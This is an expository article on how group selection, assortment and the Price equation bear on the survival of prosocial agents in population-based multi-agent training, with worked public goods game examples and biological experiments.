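# Group selection and assortment as protection for prosocial agents in population training

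## Population training and why prosocial agents lose in it

Population training is a family of machine learning methods that train many agents side by side. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. At intervals, the training process scores every agent, replaces low scorers with copies of high scorers, and makes small random changes to the copies. This resembles natural selection and borrows some of its vocabulary, such as *fitness*, which here means the score that determines how often the process copies an agent.

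The scheme causes a problem when agents interact and their interests conflict. A *prosocial* agent, one that lowers its own return to benefit others in its group, raises the scores of the agents it competes with. A *selfish* agent, one that maximises its own return, takes the benefit, gives up nothing and leaves more copies. Biologists have long argued over the same problem of how helping can spread when it leaves the helper worse off than those it helps. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that it can spread only if helpers get enough help from others to make up the loss. Two of the answers from biology, group selection and assortment, also apply to trained agents. In group selection, some groups contribute more copies to the next generation than others. In assortment, helpers tend to meet helpers.

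### The public goods game

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by defecting (withholding help), yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes two familiar cases: free-riders who enjoy a public good without contributing to it, and a common resource that collapses because everyone takes too much.

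In the public goods game, which models the free-rider case, each of the n players in a group decides whether to contribute. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by c and produces a benefit B, which is split equally among all n members, including the contributor. A player who doesn't contribute avoids this loss and still gets a full share of the benefit from others' contributions.

This is a dilemma because B/n < c < B. Since B is greater than c, every contribution adds more to the group than it costs, and the group does best when everyone contributes. But the contributor's own share, B/n, falls short of the cost by c − B/n, which is the net cost of contributing. Many papers, including *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), write the benefit as a multiple of the cost. That review's condition that the multiplier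 be smaller than the number of players is the same as B/n < c.

Take five players, with c = 1 and B = 3. Each contribution gives 0.6 to every member, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.4. Suppose prosocial agents always contribute and selfish agents never do.

| Prosocial agents in the group | Score of each prosocial agent | Score of each selfish agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
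| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

In every mixed group, the selfish agents score exactly 1 point more than the prosocial ones, because all five members receive the same share of the pot and only the prosocial ones have contributed c. This is true for any B. Even if B/n were larger than c, so that contributors gained from their own contributions, the free-riders in their group would still score c more. Fletcher and Doebeli call that case weak altruism and the case B/n < c strong altruism. Marshall (2014), in *Generalizations of Hamilton's rule applied to non-additive public goods games*, would not call the case B/n > c altruism, because the contributor gains from contributing.

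This gap of c between two agents in the same group is different from the gain an agent makes by switching. A prosocial agent in a group with three contributors, including itself, scores 0.8. If it stops contributing, two contributors remain and it scores 1.2. It gains 0.4, which is c − B/n, because it saves its cost but loses its share of its own contribution. Under random matching, this gain of 0.4, rather than the gap of 1, determines how fast selection proceeds.

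### One cycle of population training

The best-known algorithm of this kind is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They built it to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network trains, such as the learning rate. Each member of the population has its own network weights, which determine its behaviour, and its own hyperparameters. The algorithm evaluates each member's performance as it trains and, once the member has trained long enough since its last change, compares it with the rest. In one version, if the member ranks in the bottom 20%, the algorithm replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random member of the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, and the member resumes training. Because the weights are copied too,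 the member starts with everything its source has learned.

This procedure does not require members to interact. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models, where they say it has seen little use so far. Each model practised alone on puzzles, mathematics or office tasks, so one model's progress did not lower another's test score. The dilemma arises only when members play with each other, because an agent's score then depends on the other agents' behaviour as well as its own.

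Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) set up a system of this second kind in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two apple-gathering games, Cleanup and Harvest. One cycle of their training runs as follows.

1. The system samples five agents from a population of 50.
2. A *matchmaking* rule decides which agents play together. The plainest rule draws them uniformly at random.
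3. The five agents play one episode of 1,000 time steps, while hundreds of other groups play in parallel.
4. Each agent adjusts its weights in response to the rewards it received.
5. The system updates each agent's fitness, a running average of its episode returns. The newest episode carries a weight of one thousandth, so the average reaches back over roughly a thousand episodes.
6. Once an agent has a long enough record (four million steps of play), it becomes eligible for evolution. Weaker agents give way to copies of stronger ones, and the system randomly alters some of the copied settings.

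### Learning and selection

Two processes run in this cycle at different speeds. The fast one is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions during its lifetime and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. The slow one is *selection*, which changes the make-up of the population by copying some agents and discarding others. Jaderberg and colleagues call the combination a "two-timescale learning system".

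Learning and selection can optimize different quantities. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models population-based training mathematically, with each network lowering a loss by gradient steps while the population as a whole moves toward higher values of a separate fitness function. Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the two be correlated. A designer can therefore let agents learn from one signal and copy them according to another, and several protections for prosocial agents depend on this separation.

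Left alone, however, both processes push towards selfishness in the public goods game. Contributing changes an agent's own reward by B/n − c, whatever the others do. This is −0.4 in the example, so an agent that learns from its own reward learns to stop contributing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that when the game is played once, defection is the only equilibrium in which every learner is making its best response.

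The resemblance to selection is mathematical. In the *replicator equation*, the standard equation for selection in a large population, each type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population average. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) shows that policy gradient, a basic learning rule, changes an agent's preferences among its actions by a formula of the same form. In this sense, a single learner behaves like a population of competing fixed strategies.

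If learning erodes contribution anyway, a prosocial disposition can last only in a part of the agent that learning does not change. Wang and colleagues put it in the reward. Their agents learn from the game's own reward plus an extra term, which a very small neural network computes from how well all the players are doing. Only evolution changes this network's weights. A suitable extra term can make helping rewarding, so the agent learns to help. But selection copies agents based on a running average that counts only apples and penalties, not the extra term.

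An exception arises when the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past moves, because concern for others may then gain an agent at least as much as it gives up. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, find that in most classical two-player repeated games selection on long-run payoffs favours learning rules with some regard for the other player. Geng and colleagues derive a condition for one such case, a repeated game in which a player gives up c to give the other player B. Two agents that repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at more than c/(B − c) of the present one, which is one half when c = 1 and B = 3. This kind of reciprocity requires partners who can return the help, so it does not protect an agent that unconditionally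 helps strangers in one-off encounters.

### What random matching does to the population

Losing inside every group does not by itself settle an agent's fate, since the copying step compares scores across the whole population. Let p be the prosocial share of a large population, and let the matchmaking rule form groups at random. A prosocial agent then has p(n − 1) prosocial co-players on average. So does a selfish one. Both types receive the same average benefit from others, and their average scores are

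prosocial: p(n − 1)B/n + B/n − c

selfish: p(n − 1)B/n

The common term cancels, and selfish agents lead by c − B/n. In the example they lead by 0.4 whether prosocial agents make up 1% of the population or 99%. (The lead is smaller than the 1 point inside each group because a prosocial agent always adds one contributor to its own group, and groups with more contributors score higher.)

The replicator equation for the prosocial share is then

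dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(c − B/n)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two types. *First carrot, then stick*, a paper on incentives in public goods games, also concludes from it that the population moves to full defection whenever B/n is below c.

Selfish agents can displace prosocial ones quickly. In the model of Borghi and colleagues, an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of its fitness. If each agent's fitness equals its average score, every full round of copying multiplies the ratio of prosocial to selfish agents by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. A population that begins 90% prosocial falls to 10% after eleven rounds. The average score of the whole population, p(B − c), drops from 1.8 to 0.2 over the same period, even though every round favours the higher-scoring agents.

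The bottom-20% rule can be even harsher, because it depends only on rank. Suppose 25 of 50 agents are prosocial and the scores are accurate enough to rank every selfish agent above every prosocial one. Copies of selfish agents then replace ten prosocial agents in the first round, ten more in the second and the last five in the third.

Real scores are noisier than this. At p = 0.5, the random draw of co-players gives an agent's score in a single episode a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is more than the lead of 0.4. Averaging over a hundred episodes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06. This noise delays the outcome but doesn't, on average, reverse it. Mutation may occasionally bring back a few prosocial agents, but they face the same disadvantage.

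Prosocial agents fall slightly further behind in small populations. An agent cannot be its own partner, so in a population of M agents a prosocial agent has one fewer prosocial potential partner than a selfish agent. This adds (B/n)(n − 1)/(M − 1) to the selfish lead, which rises from 0.4 to about 0.45 when M = 50. If the population shrinks to a single group, M equals n and the lead becomes c, the gap in the table. For pairs in which the whole benefit goes to the partner, *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* gives a corresponding lead of c + B/(M − 1).

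### Where a designer can intervene

The calculation assumed that agents are grouped at random and that each is scored and copied individually. A designer can change any of these conditions.

Matchmaking matters because the common term cancels only if prosocial and selfish agents have the same number of prosocial co-players on average. Fletcher and Doebeli show that when these averages differ, prosocial agents increase if the number of extra prosocial co-players they have, multiplied by B/n, exceeds the net cost c − B/n. In the example, they need an average of only two-thirds of a prosocial co-player more than selfish agents have, out of four co-players. By the same condition, matchmaking can also hurt prosocial agents. If the rule places exactly one in every group, they never meet each other and lose however large B is.

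Changing the score can reverse the incentive without changing the groups. If an agent's fitness is its group's total score, one more contribution raises that fitness by B − c, or 2 points, instead of lowering it by 0.4. A designer can apply the group score to learning, to copying, or to both. A *team reward* is a learning signal shared by all members of a team, whereas *team selection* means copying agents according to their team's score, whatever reward they learn from. Either way, the score carries less information about each member. With a team reward, it is impossible to tell from the shared number alone whose action earned it, a difficulty Du and colleagues describe as credit assignment. Under team selection, a free-rider grouped with contributors by chance gets copied along with them.

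Copying can also work on units other than the single agent. The process can copy a whole team and keep its members together, or it can copy one module of an agent separately from the rest. Wang and colleagues do the latter in one version of their system, with the network that computes the extra reward. The process can also fill a group with copies of one agent. Prosocial agents then play only with prosocial agents, and selfish agents only with selfish ones, so choosing which agents to copy also determines who plays with whom. Biologists call assortment that arises through common descent *relatedness*.

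## How prosocial agents can lose in every group and still gain overall

The share of prosocial agents falls in every mixed group, but groups with many of them earn more in total and so can contribute more copies to the next generation. If the groups differ enough in their make-up, this advantage outweighs the losses within groups, and the prosocial share of the whole population rises.

### Two groups of ten

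Suppose that B = 5 and c = 1 in the public goods game, and that every agent receives 1 extra point so no score is negative. In a group whose prosocial share is g, a selfish agent then scores 1 + 5g and a prosocial agent scores 5g. Each agent leaves one copy per point. There are two groups of ten agents, one with 8 prosocial agents and the other with 2.

| Group | Prosocial copies | Selfish copies | Prosocial share before | Prosocial share after |
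|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly prosocial | 8 × 4 = 32 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 80% | 76% |
| Mostly selfish | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 20% | 11% |
| Both together | 34 | 26 | 50% | 57% |

The overall prosocial share is higher than 44%, the plain average of the two groups' new shares, because the mostly prosocial group, whose new share is 76%, produced 42 of the 60 copies.

If each group instead has five prosocial agents, every prosocial agent scores 2.5 and every selfish agent 3.5, which gives 25 prosocial copies and 35 selfish ones. The overall prosocial share falls from 50% to 42%. The agents, the game and the total number of copies are the same as before, and only the assignment of agents to groups has changed.

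Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the pooled data. In the classic case, women were less likely than men to get into graduate school at Berkeley overall because they tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller fraction of applicants. The gap vanished when analysts looked at each department separately.

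Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, thinks the Berkeley case is a poor analogy for the evolution of helping. The overall gap at Berkeley was produced by a third variable, the choice of department. The groups of ten have no such variable, because the prosocial agents themselves cause their group's high score. Gardner says the analogy does hold when a gene that does nothing useful spreads for a while because its carriers happen to be in good condition for other reasons. The equivalent in population training would be prosocial agents that happen to play in groups with easier levels, so that their share rises for reasons unrelated to helping.

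### Splitting the change in two

George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes it easy to work out how much groups must differ for prosocial agents to gain overall. Let W be a group's average score, p the prosocial share of the whole population, and w̄ the population's average score. E is an average over groups, which for now are all the same size, and Δ is the change over one round of copying.

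After copying, each group counts in proportion to W, so the new overall share is the average of W times the group's new share, divided by w̄. Multiplying by w̄, writing the new share as g + Δg and subtracting w̄p gives

w̄Δp = E(Wg) − w̄p + E(WΔg)

Since w̄ is the average of W and p is the average of g, the first two terms on the right are the covariance of W and g. The result is the *Price equation* for groups:

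w̄Δp = Cov(W, g) + E(WΔg)

The covariance in the Price equation is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more prosocial agents score higher. The other term combines the changes within groups and is negative in a social dilemma. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions alone and holds for any scores. Making a prediction with it requires a payoff rule.

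In the public goods game a group's average score is W = 1 + (B − c)g, so the between-group term is (B − c)Var(g), where Var(g) is the variance of the prosocial share across groups. Inside a group, a prosocial agent scores c less than each selfish one and therefore c(1 − g) less than the group average. This makes WΔg equal to −cg(1 − g). Together,

w̄Δp = (B − c)Var(g) − cE[g(1 − g)]

In the example, Var(g) is 0.09 and g(1 − g) is 0.16 in both groups. The between-group term is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16, so they sum to 0.20. Dividing by the average score of 3 gives 0.067, which is the rise in the prosocial share from 50% to 57%.

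Both quantities are parts of one total. If a prosocial agent counts as 1 and a selfish agent as 0, the variance among all agents is p(1 − p), and it equals Var(g) plus E[g(1 − g)]. Let F be the between-group share of this variance, Var(g)/[p(1 − p)]. Substituting F gives

w̄Δp = p(1 − p)[(B − c)F − c(1 − F)] = p(1 − p)(BF − c)

Prosocial agents gain overall exactly when B times F exceeds c. In the example, F must exceed c/B = 0.2, and it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If each group instead had five prosocial agents, the groups would not differ, F would be zero, and prosocial agents would lose overall.

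### Random groups and Hamilton's rule

Groups drawn at random also differ, because some get more prosocial agents by chance. The variance of the prosocial share in a random sample of n agents is p(1 − p)/n, so F = 1/n. The condition then becomes B/n > c, the reverse of the inequality that makes the game a dilemma. In groups of ten, F is 0.1, half of what the example needs. Random matching always produces some selection between groups in favour of prosocial agents, but in a dilemma it is too weak to close the selfish agents' lead of c − B/n.

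F includes each agent's own contribution to its group's make-up, which is why it isn't zero in random groups. Assortment, r, leaves the agent itself out. It is the prosocial share among a prosocial agent's co-players minus the share among a selfish agent's co-players, averaged over all agents of each type. An agent makes up 1/n of its group and its co-players the remaining (n − 1)/n, so

F = 1/n + r(n − 1)/n

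In the 8-and-2 example, a prosocial agent has on average 5.8 prosocial co-players out of nine and a selfish agent has 3.2, so r = 2.6/9, or about 0.29. An even split, with five prosocial agents in each group, is worse for them than a random split. It gives each prosocial agent four prosocial co-players and each selfish agent five, so r is negative, at −1/9.

Inserting this expression for F into BF > c and rearranging gives Fletcher and Doebeli's condition again, with r(n − 1) as the number of extra prosocial co-players:

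r × B(n − 1)/n > c − B/n

This is *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It is usually written rb > c, meaning that an act of helping spreads if the benefit b to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness r of helper and recipient, exceeds the cost c to the helper. Here b is the total benefit a contribution gives the other members, B(n − 1)/n, and the contributor's net cost, c − B/n, replaces the c in the rule. In the example, rb is 0.29 × 4.5, or about 1.3, well above the net cost of 0.5.

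The same rule also fits the earlier form of the condition, with F in place of relatedness, B as the benefit and the full c as the cost. FB is then 1.8 and c is 1, which gives the same margin of 0.8. Multiplying F by a benefit that leaves out the contributor's own share would be an error, because it mixes the two forms.

### Why the groups must be re-formed

The gain in the example does not last if each group's copies stay together and keep playing, so that the groups grow at different rates and never mix. F and the overall share must then weight each group by its size.

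| Round | Share in mostly prosocial group | Share in mostly selfish group | First group's part of population | F | Overall prosocial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 11% | 70% | 0.36 | 57% |
| 2 | 72% | 4% | 87% | 0.22 | 63% |
| 3 | 66% | <1% | 96% | 0.08 | 64% |
| 4 | 60% | <1% | 99% | 0.02 | 60% |
| 5 | 53% | <1% | >99% | <0.01 | 53% |
| 6 | 45% | <1% | >99% | <0.01 | 45% |

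The overall prosocial share rises for three rounds, then falls as soon as F drops below 0.2. By then the successful group makes up nearly the whole population, so it has almost no other group to outgrow, and the selfish agents' share within it is still rising. If the process instead pooled all agents after every round and sorted them into new groups with F reset to 0.36, the prosocial share would reach 80% after six rounds.

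For prosocial agents to gain overall, the new groups formed after pooling must differ by more than chance would produce. If the process mixes everyone and draws new groups of ten at random, F is 0.1 and prosocial agents decline from the first round. The process could instead start each group with a few agents and fill it with their copies, or replace unproductive groups with offshoots of productive ones.

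The result also depends on where the copies compete for places. Suppose each of the two original groups supplies exactly ten agents to the next generation, regardless of its score. Both groups then count equally, the between-group term is zero, and the overall share falls to 44%, the plain average of 76% and 11%. A training process that replaces the worst agents in each group with copies of the best agents in the same group can therefore give prosocial agents no advantage, even if it sorts agents perfectly.

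### Measuring the effect in bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built a population to test whether real populations ever show differences of the size the arithmetic requires. They engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Producers release a signalling molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell that absorbs it. Nonproducers absorb the molecule but do not make it, which saves the resources needed to make it. Because the pair of strains was artificial, it had no evolutionary history that could have left hidden defences against free-riders.

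The team mixed the strains in twelve proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew each mixture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. The producers' share did not increase in any of the mixed cultures. But cultures that began with a higher share of producers grew larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between starting share and final size. When the team pooled the ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

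In those trials the experimenters set the differences between cultures by hand, but next they let the differences arise by chance. They diluted an even mixture until each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells, let the founders multiply without the antibiotic, and then added it. With few enough founders, producers gained overall. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with two to three founders per well, pooling all the wells after each round, producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds.

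This is consistent with the result that random groups are never different enough, because the founders were chosen at random but the costs and benefits fell on their descendants. A group that grows from k random founders has an F of about 1/k, however many members it ends with. Averaged over the wells that receive any cells, F is roughly 0.5 with a mean of 2.4 founders and less than 0.06 with a mean of 19.2. The members of such a group are mostly copies of one another, so the assortment here is relatedness.

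The effect also depended on timing. If the cultures grew until they stopped on their own, those that began with 20% and 80% producers reached similar sizes, and Chuang and colleagues note that the paradox then cannot occur. A ceiling on scores would also prevent it in population training, because once every group reaches the maximum, W no longer varies between groups and the between-group term is zero.

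A second experiment shows how demanding the condition can be. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that spreads over soft surfaces by secreting a lubricant. They engineered a strain whose secretion rate they could set, and grew it with a strain that secretes none. When each strain grew alone on a nine-centimetre dish, secreting colonies reached the edge within a day, while non-secreting colonies stayed less than a centimetre wide. In mixed colonies, the secreting strain's share of the population fell at every starting proportion.

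The team fitted a model to these results and simulated a population of many colonies with different mixtures. They calculated relatedness from the mean and variance of the colonies' shares, the same way as F is calculated. Starting from an evenly split population, secreting bacteria gained overall when relatedness exceeded 0.53, but took over completely only when it exceeded 0.84. Founding colonies at random would produce a relatedness of 0.84 if they received an average of 0.65 cells each, which would leave about half of them with no cells.

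Diminishing returns explain much of this. Colonies grew more as the share of secreting bacteria rose to about half, but further increases added very little growth. In the public goods game, each extra contributor adds the same amount, so the threshold stays at c/B as cooperation spreads. For the bacteria, the threshold rises as cooperation spreads, because a colony with 90% secreting bacteria grows only slightly more than one with 60%. At intermediate levels of relatedness, the two types end up coexisting.

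The natural strain secretes lubricant only when it has carbon to spare, so helping barely reduces its fitness. In simulations by de Vargas Roditi and colleagues, it gained at every level of relatedness, which suggests that lowering c can help prosocial agents more than raising F.

### One process or two?

Biologists have argued for decades about what to call this process. *Kin selection* is selection in which help tends to go to relatives, who are likely to share the helper's genes. It describes the experiment well, because the producers in the diluted wells mostly helped copies of themselves. But the wells with more producers also outgrew the others, which sounds like group selection. This leaves open whether kin selection and group selection are separate processes or two descriptions of the same one.

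Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner hold that group selection and kin selection are the same, and Gardner concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing". He argues from the Price equation, in which selection on a trait is the covariance between the trait and fitness across all individuals. The group approach splits this covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. The kin approach splits it into the effect of partners' traits on an individual's fitness and the effect of the individual's own trait. In the example, the group approach gives 0.36 − 0.16 and the kin approach gives 0.325 − 0.125, and both equal 0.20.

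*Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) applies the claim to a disputed model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, in which groups grow, occasionally split and exchange migrants. Traulsen and Nowak had challenged the idea that kin selection could account for the model's results. Helping spreads in the model if b/c exceeds 1 plus the ratio of group size to the number of groups plus the ratio of the migration rate to the probability of splitting. Lehmann and colleagues derived the same condition with the methods of kin selection. Splitting and migration are so rare in the model that every group has time to become the offspring of a single ancestor, which maximizes relatedness within groups.

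Their analysis also shows that helping does so well there because whole groups, drawn from the entire population, compete with one another. In models where individuals compete for places near where they were born, helpers' relatives take places from one another, which can completely cancel the benefit of helping. This is how kin selection explains the flaw in copying only within groups.

The economist Matthijs van Veelen rejects the equivalence in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), where he separates two questions that people in the debate tend to conflate. The first is whether the assortment comes from common descent. If helpers find each other in some other way, groups of helpers can prosper without kinship, and he would not call that kin selection. The second is whether Hamilton's rule correctly predicts the direction of selection. He grants that it does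 when each contribution has the same effect regardless of how many others contribute. When a contribution makes a difference only if enough others contribute too, he argues, no meaningful definition of b and c makes the rule correct in every case.

A small example shows the difficulty. Two agents meet, and helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 2. If both help, each receives 2 more. With r = 0.2, prosocial agents increase if

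0.2 × 2 + (0.2 + 0.8p) × 2 > 1

which is true only when p is above 12.5%. Below that share they decline, although the costs, the benefits and the assortment are the same. The second term comes from the extended rule that van Veelen derives in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, where every kind of interaction between helpers adds a benefit with its own relatedness. One can still force the case into rb > c by fitting a straight line to the scores, and the fitted rule will always give the right direction. But the fitted b and c then change with the make-up of the population, so they no longer measure what helping does.

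Researchers dispute whether this refutes the equivalence. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) found that a well-known argument for the equivalence, by the biologist David Queller, fails in a simple model. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* replies that the model supports Queller's argument when analysed as he intended. The disagreement is largely about what b and c should mean.

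The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts much of the mathematics but objects to what people infer from it. Two formulas can agree on the total change while representing different causes. Suppose that some agents are better at gathering apples and neither help nor harm anyone. Groups with more of these agents have higher average scores, so the between-group term of the Price equation is positive even though no group-level process is involved. An alternative method, contextual analysis, tests whether an agent's group affects its score after accounting for the agent's own trait, and would find no group effect here. Thies and Watson (2019) trace such conflicts between the two methods to different underlying causal models.

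*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, October 2026) reviews 94 studies that model group or multilevel selection. Of the 68 that discuss equivalence, 39 treat it as dependent on the case, 14 accept it as mathematics but not as explanation, 12 accept it without that qualification, and 3 reject it. One author did all the classifying, and the search favoured papers that explicitly mention group selection or altruism, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but outright rejection is clearly rare. Martins and Nomura conclude that the dispute is often about what follows from the equivalence, and less about whether some form of it exists.

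For a designer who trains agents on the public goods game, the threshold is the same whether one calls the process group selection or kin selection. F must exceed c/B, and both methods predict the same share of prosocial agents after the next round.

These objections affect what a designer should measure. If rewards have thresholds or diminishing returns, a single estimate of B and c can be misleading. It is safer to measure both types' scores in groups of every composition and compute the change from those. A positive between-group term is also weak evidence that agents are helping each other, because agents that score well on their own produce one too. Detecting help requires making an agent's co-players more prosocial, keeping the agent the same, and checking whether its score rises.

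Kin accounting is more practical when agents change partners often. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that splitting selection into between-group and within-group terms requires a population with distinct groups, while Hamilton's rule holds for any population structure. An agent whose fitness is averaged over a thousand episodes with different co-players doesn't belong to any single group, but it is still easy to record its average number of prosocial co-players, which is the only data needed to calculate relatedness (r).

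Birch also warns that we can't tell from the value of r where the assortment comes from, and that its source can determine whether helping is stable. If the matchmaking rule groups agents by a visible signal, an r of 0.29 lasts only until selfish agents acquire the signal. If groups consist of copies of a few founders, a selfish mutant that founds a group ends up mostly among its own copies, with few prosocial agents to exploit.

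## Selection between whole groups

In the examples so far, the process copied agents one at a time, and groups mattered only by affecting their members' scores. A process can also copy and delete whole groups. A successful group then passes on its make-up intact, without re-sorting of agents between rounds. But free-riders keep multiplying inside each group between copies, so the outcome depends on how quickly groups replace one another compared with how quickly agents replace one another within them.

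### Groups that fill up and split

Traulsen and Nowak's model, published in 2006, contains m groups with at most n members each. Each step runs as follows.

1. One individual reproduces. It can come from any group, but individuals with higher fitness have a better chance.
2. The offspring joins its parent's group.
3. If the group is now full, a random member usually dies and the group carries on. Occasionally, with a small probability q, the group splits instead. Its members scatter at random into two new groups, and a randomly chosen group disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m.

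Members of groups with many prosocial agents reproduce faster, so these groups fill up and split more often, even though no step compares the groups' scores.

Traulsen and Nowak solved the case in which splits are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. Nearly every group then comes to contain only one type before it splits. For a single prosocial newcomer's type to take over the population, its descendants must first take over its own group, and copies of that group must then replace all the others.

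The chance of this is easy to work out for the public goods game. In a population of N, a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N. A small fitness advantage a multiplies this chance by about 1 + a(N − 1)/2. If fitness changes by a small amount ε per point of payoff, a prosocial agent has a disadvantage of εc inside its group, while an all-prosocial group has an advantage of ε(B − c) over an all-selfish one. The newcomer's overall chance is

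(1/n)[1 − εc(n − 1)/2] × (1/m)[1 + ε(B − c)(m − 1)/2]

Selection favours prosocial agents if this exceeds 1/(nm), the chance of a newcomer whose behaviour makes no difference. For small ε, that requires (B − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1), or

B/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1)

Traulsen and Nowak's formula looks slightly different because their benefit b goes only to the other members and their cost is the helper's net loss. In the notation of Hamilton's rule, these are B(n − 1)/n and c − B/n. With b and c defined their way, the same condition is b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which becomes their well-known rule, b/c > 1 + n/m, when there are many groups.

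With 50 agents, B = 3 and c = 1, the outcome depends on how the agents are grouped. In ten groups of five, B/c has to exceed 1 + 4/9, or about 1.4, so selection comfortably favours prosocial agents. In five groups of ten, it has to exceed 1 + 9/4 = 3.25, so selection favours selfish ones. The short rule wrongly predicts that selection favours prosocial agents in this second case, because b is 2.7 and the net cost is 0.7, a ratio of about 3.9, which is above 1 + 10/5 = 3. The full condition is therefore safer when there are only a few groups.

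When payoffs have little effect on fitness, a newcomer that selection "favours" is also only slightly more likely to take over than a neutral one, which has a 2% chance in a population of 50 agents.

Migration makes the condition harder to meet because a selfish migrant is more likely to take over a prosocial group than a prosocial migrant is to take over a selfish one. The rule becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + z, where z is the migration rate divided by q, or roughly the number of migrants a group sends out in its lifetime. With 50 groups of 20, the threshold is 1.4 without migration and 3.4 when each group sends out about two migrants in its lifetime.

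That result applies to agents that help unconditionally. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) studies agents that help in the first round of a repeated public goods game and continue only if enough of their group did the same. In its model, each group in a new generation descends from one group in the last, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be the parent, and some members then migrate at random. If the game lasts one round and B is three times c, rare prosocial agents can spread only with less than one migrant per group per generation. If it lasts 1,000 rounds, the formula for large groups and weak selection gives a limit of about six migrants, or about ten if the benefits are somewhat larger.

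Repetition helps because common descent still gathers rare prosocial agents in a few groups, where they benefit from hundreds of rounds of cooperation. In other groups, they lose points by helping for one round, then stop. They are still altruists in the strict sense that each would score higher by never helping.

### How strong group competition has to be

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, chance makes the groups differ. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, examine the opposite extreme, a population of very many, very large groups, where chance plays no part. They track f, the density of groups with each prosocial share g. Let L(g) be the selfish agents' lead over prosocial ones inside such a group, W(g) the group's average score and w̄ the average over all groups. The *two-level replicator equation* is

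∂f/∂t = ∂/∂g[g(1 − g)L(g)f] + λf[W(g) − w̄]

The first term on the right moves every group towards selfishness, as the ordinary replicator equation does. The second makes groups with above-average scores more common. The number λ measures the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. It depends on both how often groups replace one another and how much their scores matter when they do.

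Prosocial agents survive in the long run if λ exceeds a threshold. To see where it comes from, consider groups that start out almost entirely prosocial. Their few selfish members multiply at a rate of about L(1), so the longer the process runs, the closer to all-prosocial a group must have started if it is still to be mostly prosocial now. Suppose the fraction of groups that start with a selfish share below u is proportional to u^θ. If the groups are evenly spread over all compositions, θ is 1, and a larger θ means that nearly all-prosocial groups are scarcer. The stock of mostly prosocial groups then shrinks at the rate θL(1). At the same time, these groups outgrow all-selfish groups at the rate λ[W(1) − W(0)]. They hold on if the growth is faster than the shrinkage, which gives the threshold

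λ* = θL(1)/[W(1) − W(0)]

In the public goods game with B = 3 and c = 1, L(1) = 1, W(1) = 2 and W(0) = 0, so the threshold λ* is 0.5 when θ = 1 and 1.5 when θ = 3. Above the threshold, the population's average score settles at W(1) − θL(1)/λ. When θ = 1, this score is 1.0 at λ = 1 and 1.9 at λ = 10.

*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022) proves that this threshold holds for any smooth scoring rule under which selfish agents outscore prosocial ones within every group and all-prosocial groups outscore all-selfish ones. The starting population matters so much because the equation creates no new prosocial groups. If no group begins close to all-prosocial, θ is infinite and no amount of group competition is enough. If some groups begin with no selfish members, θ is zero and any amount of competition is enough, because those groups have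 no free-riders to multiply. Mutation, which the equation omits, would remove that protection by introducing selfish agents into these groups.

### The shadow of individual selection

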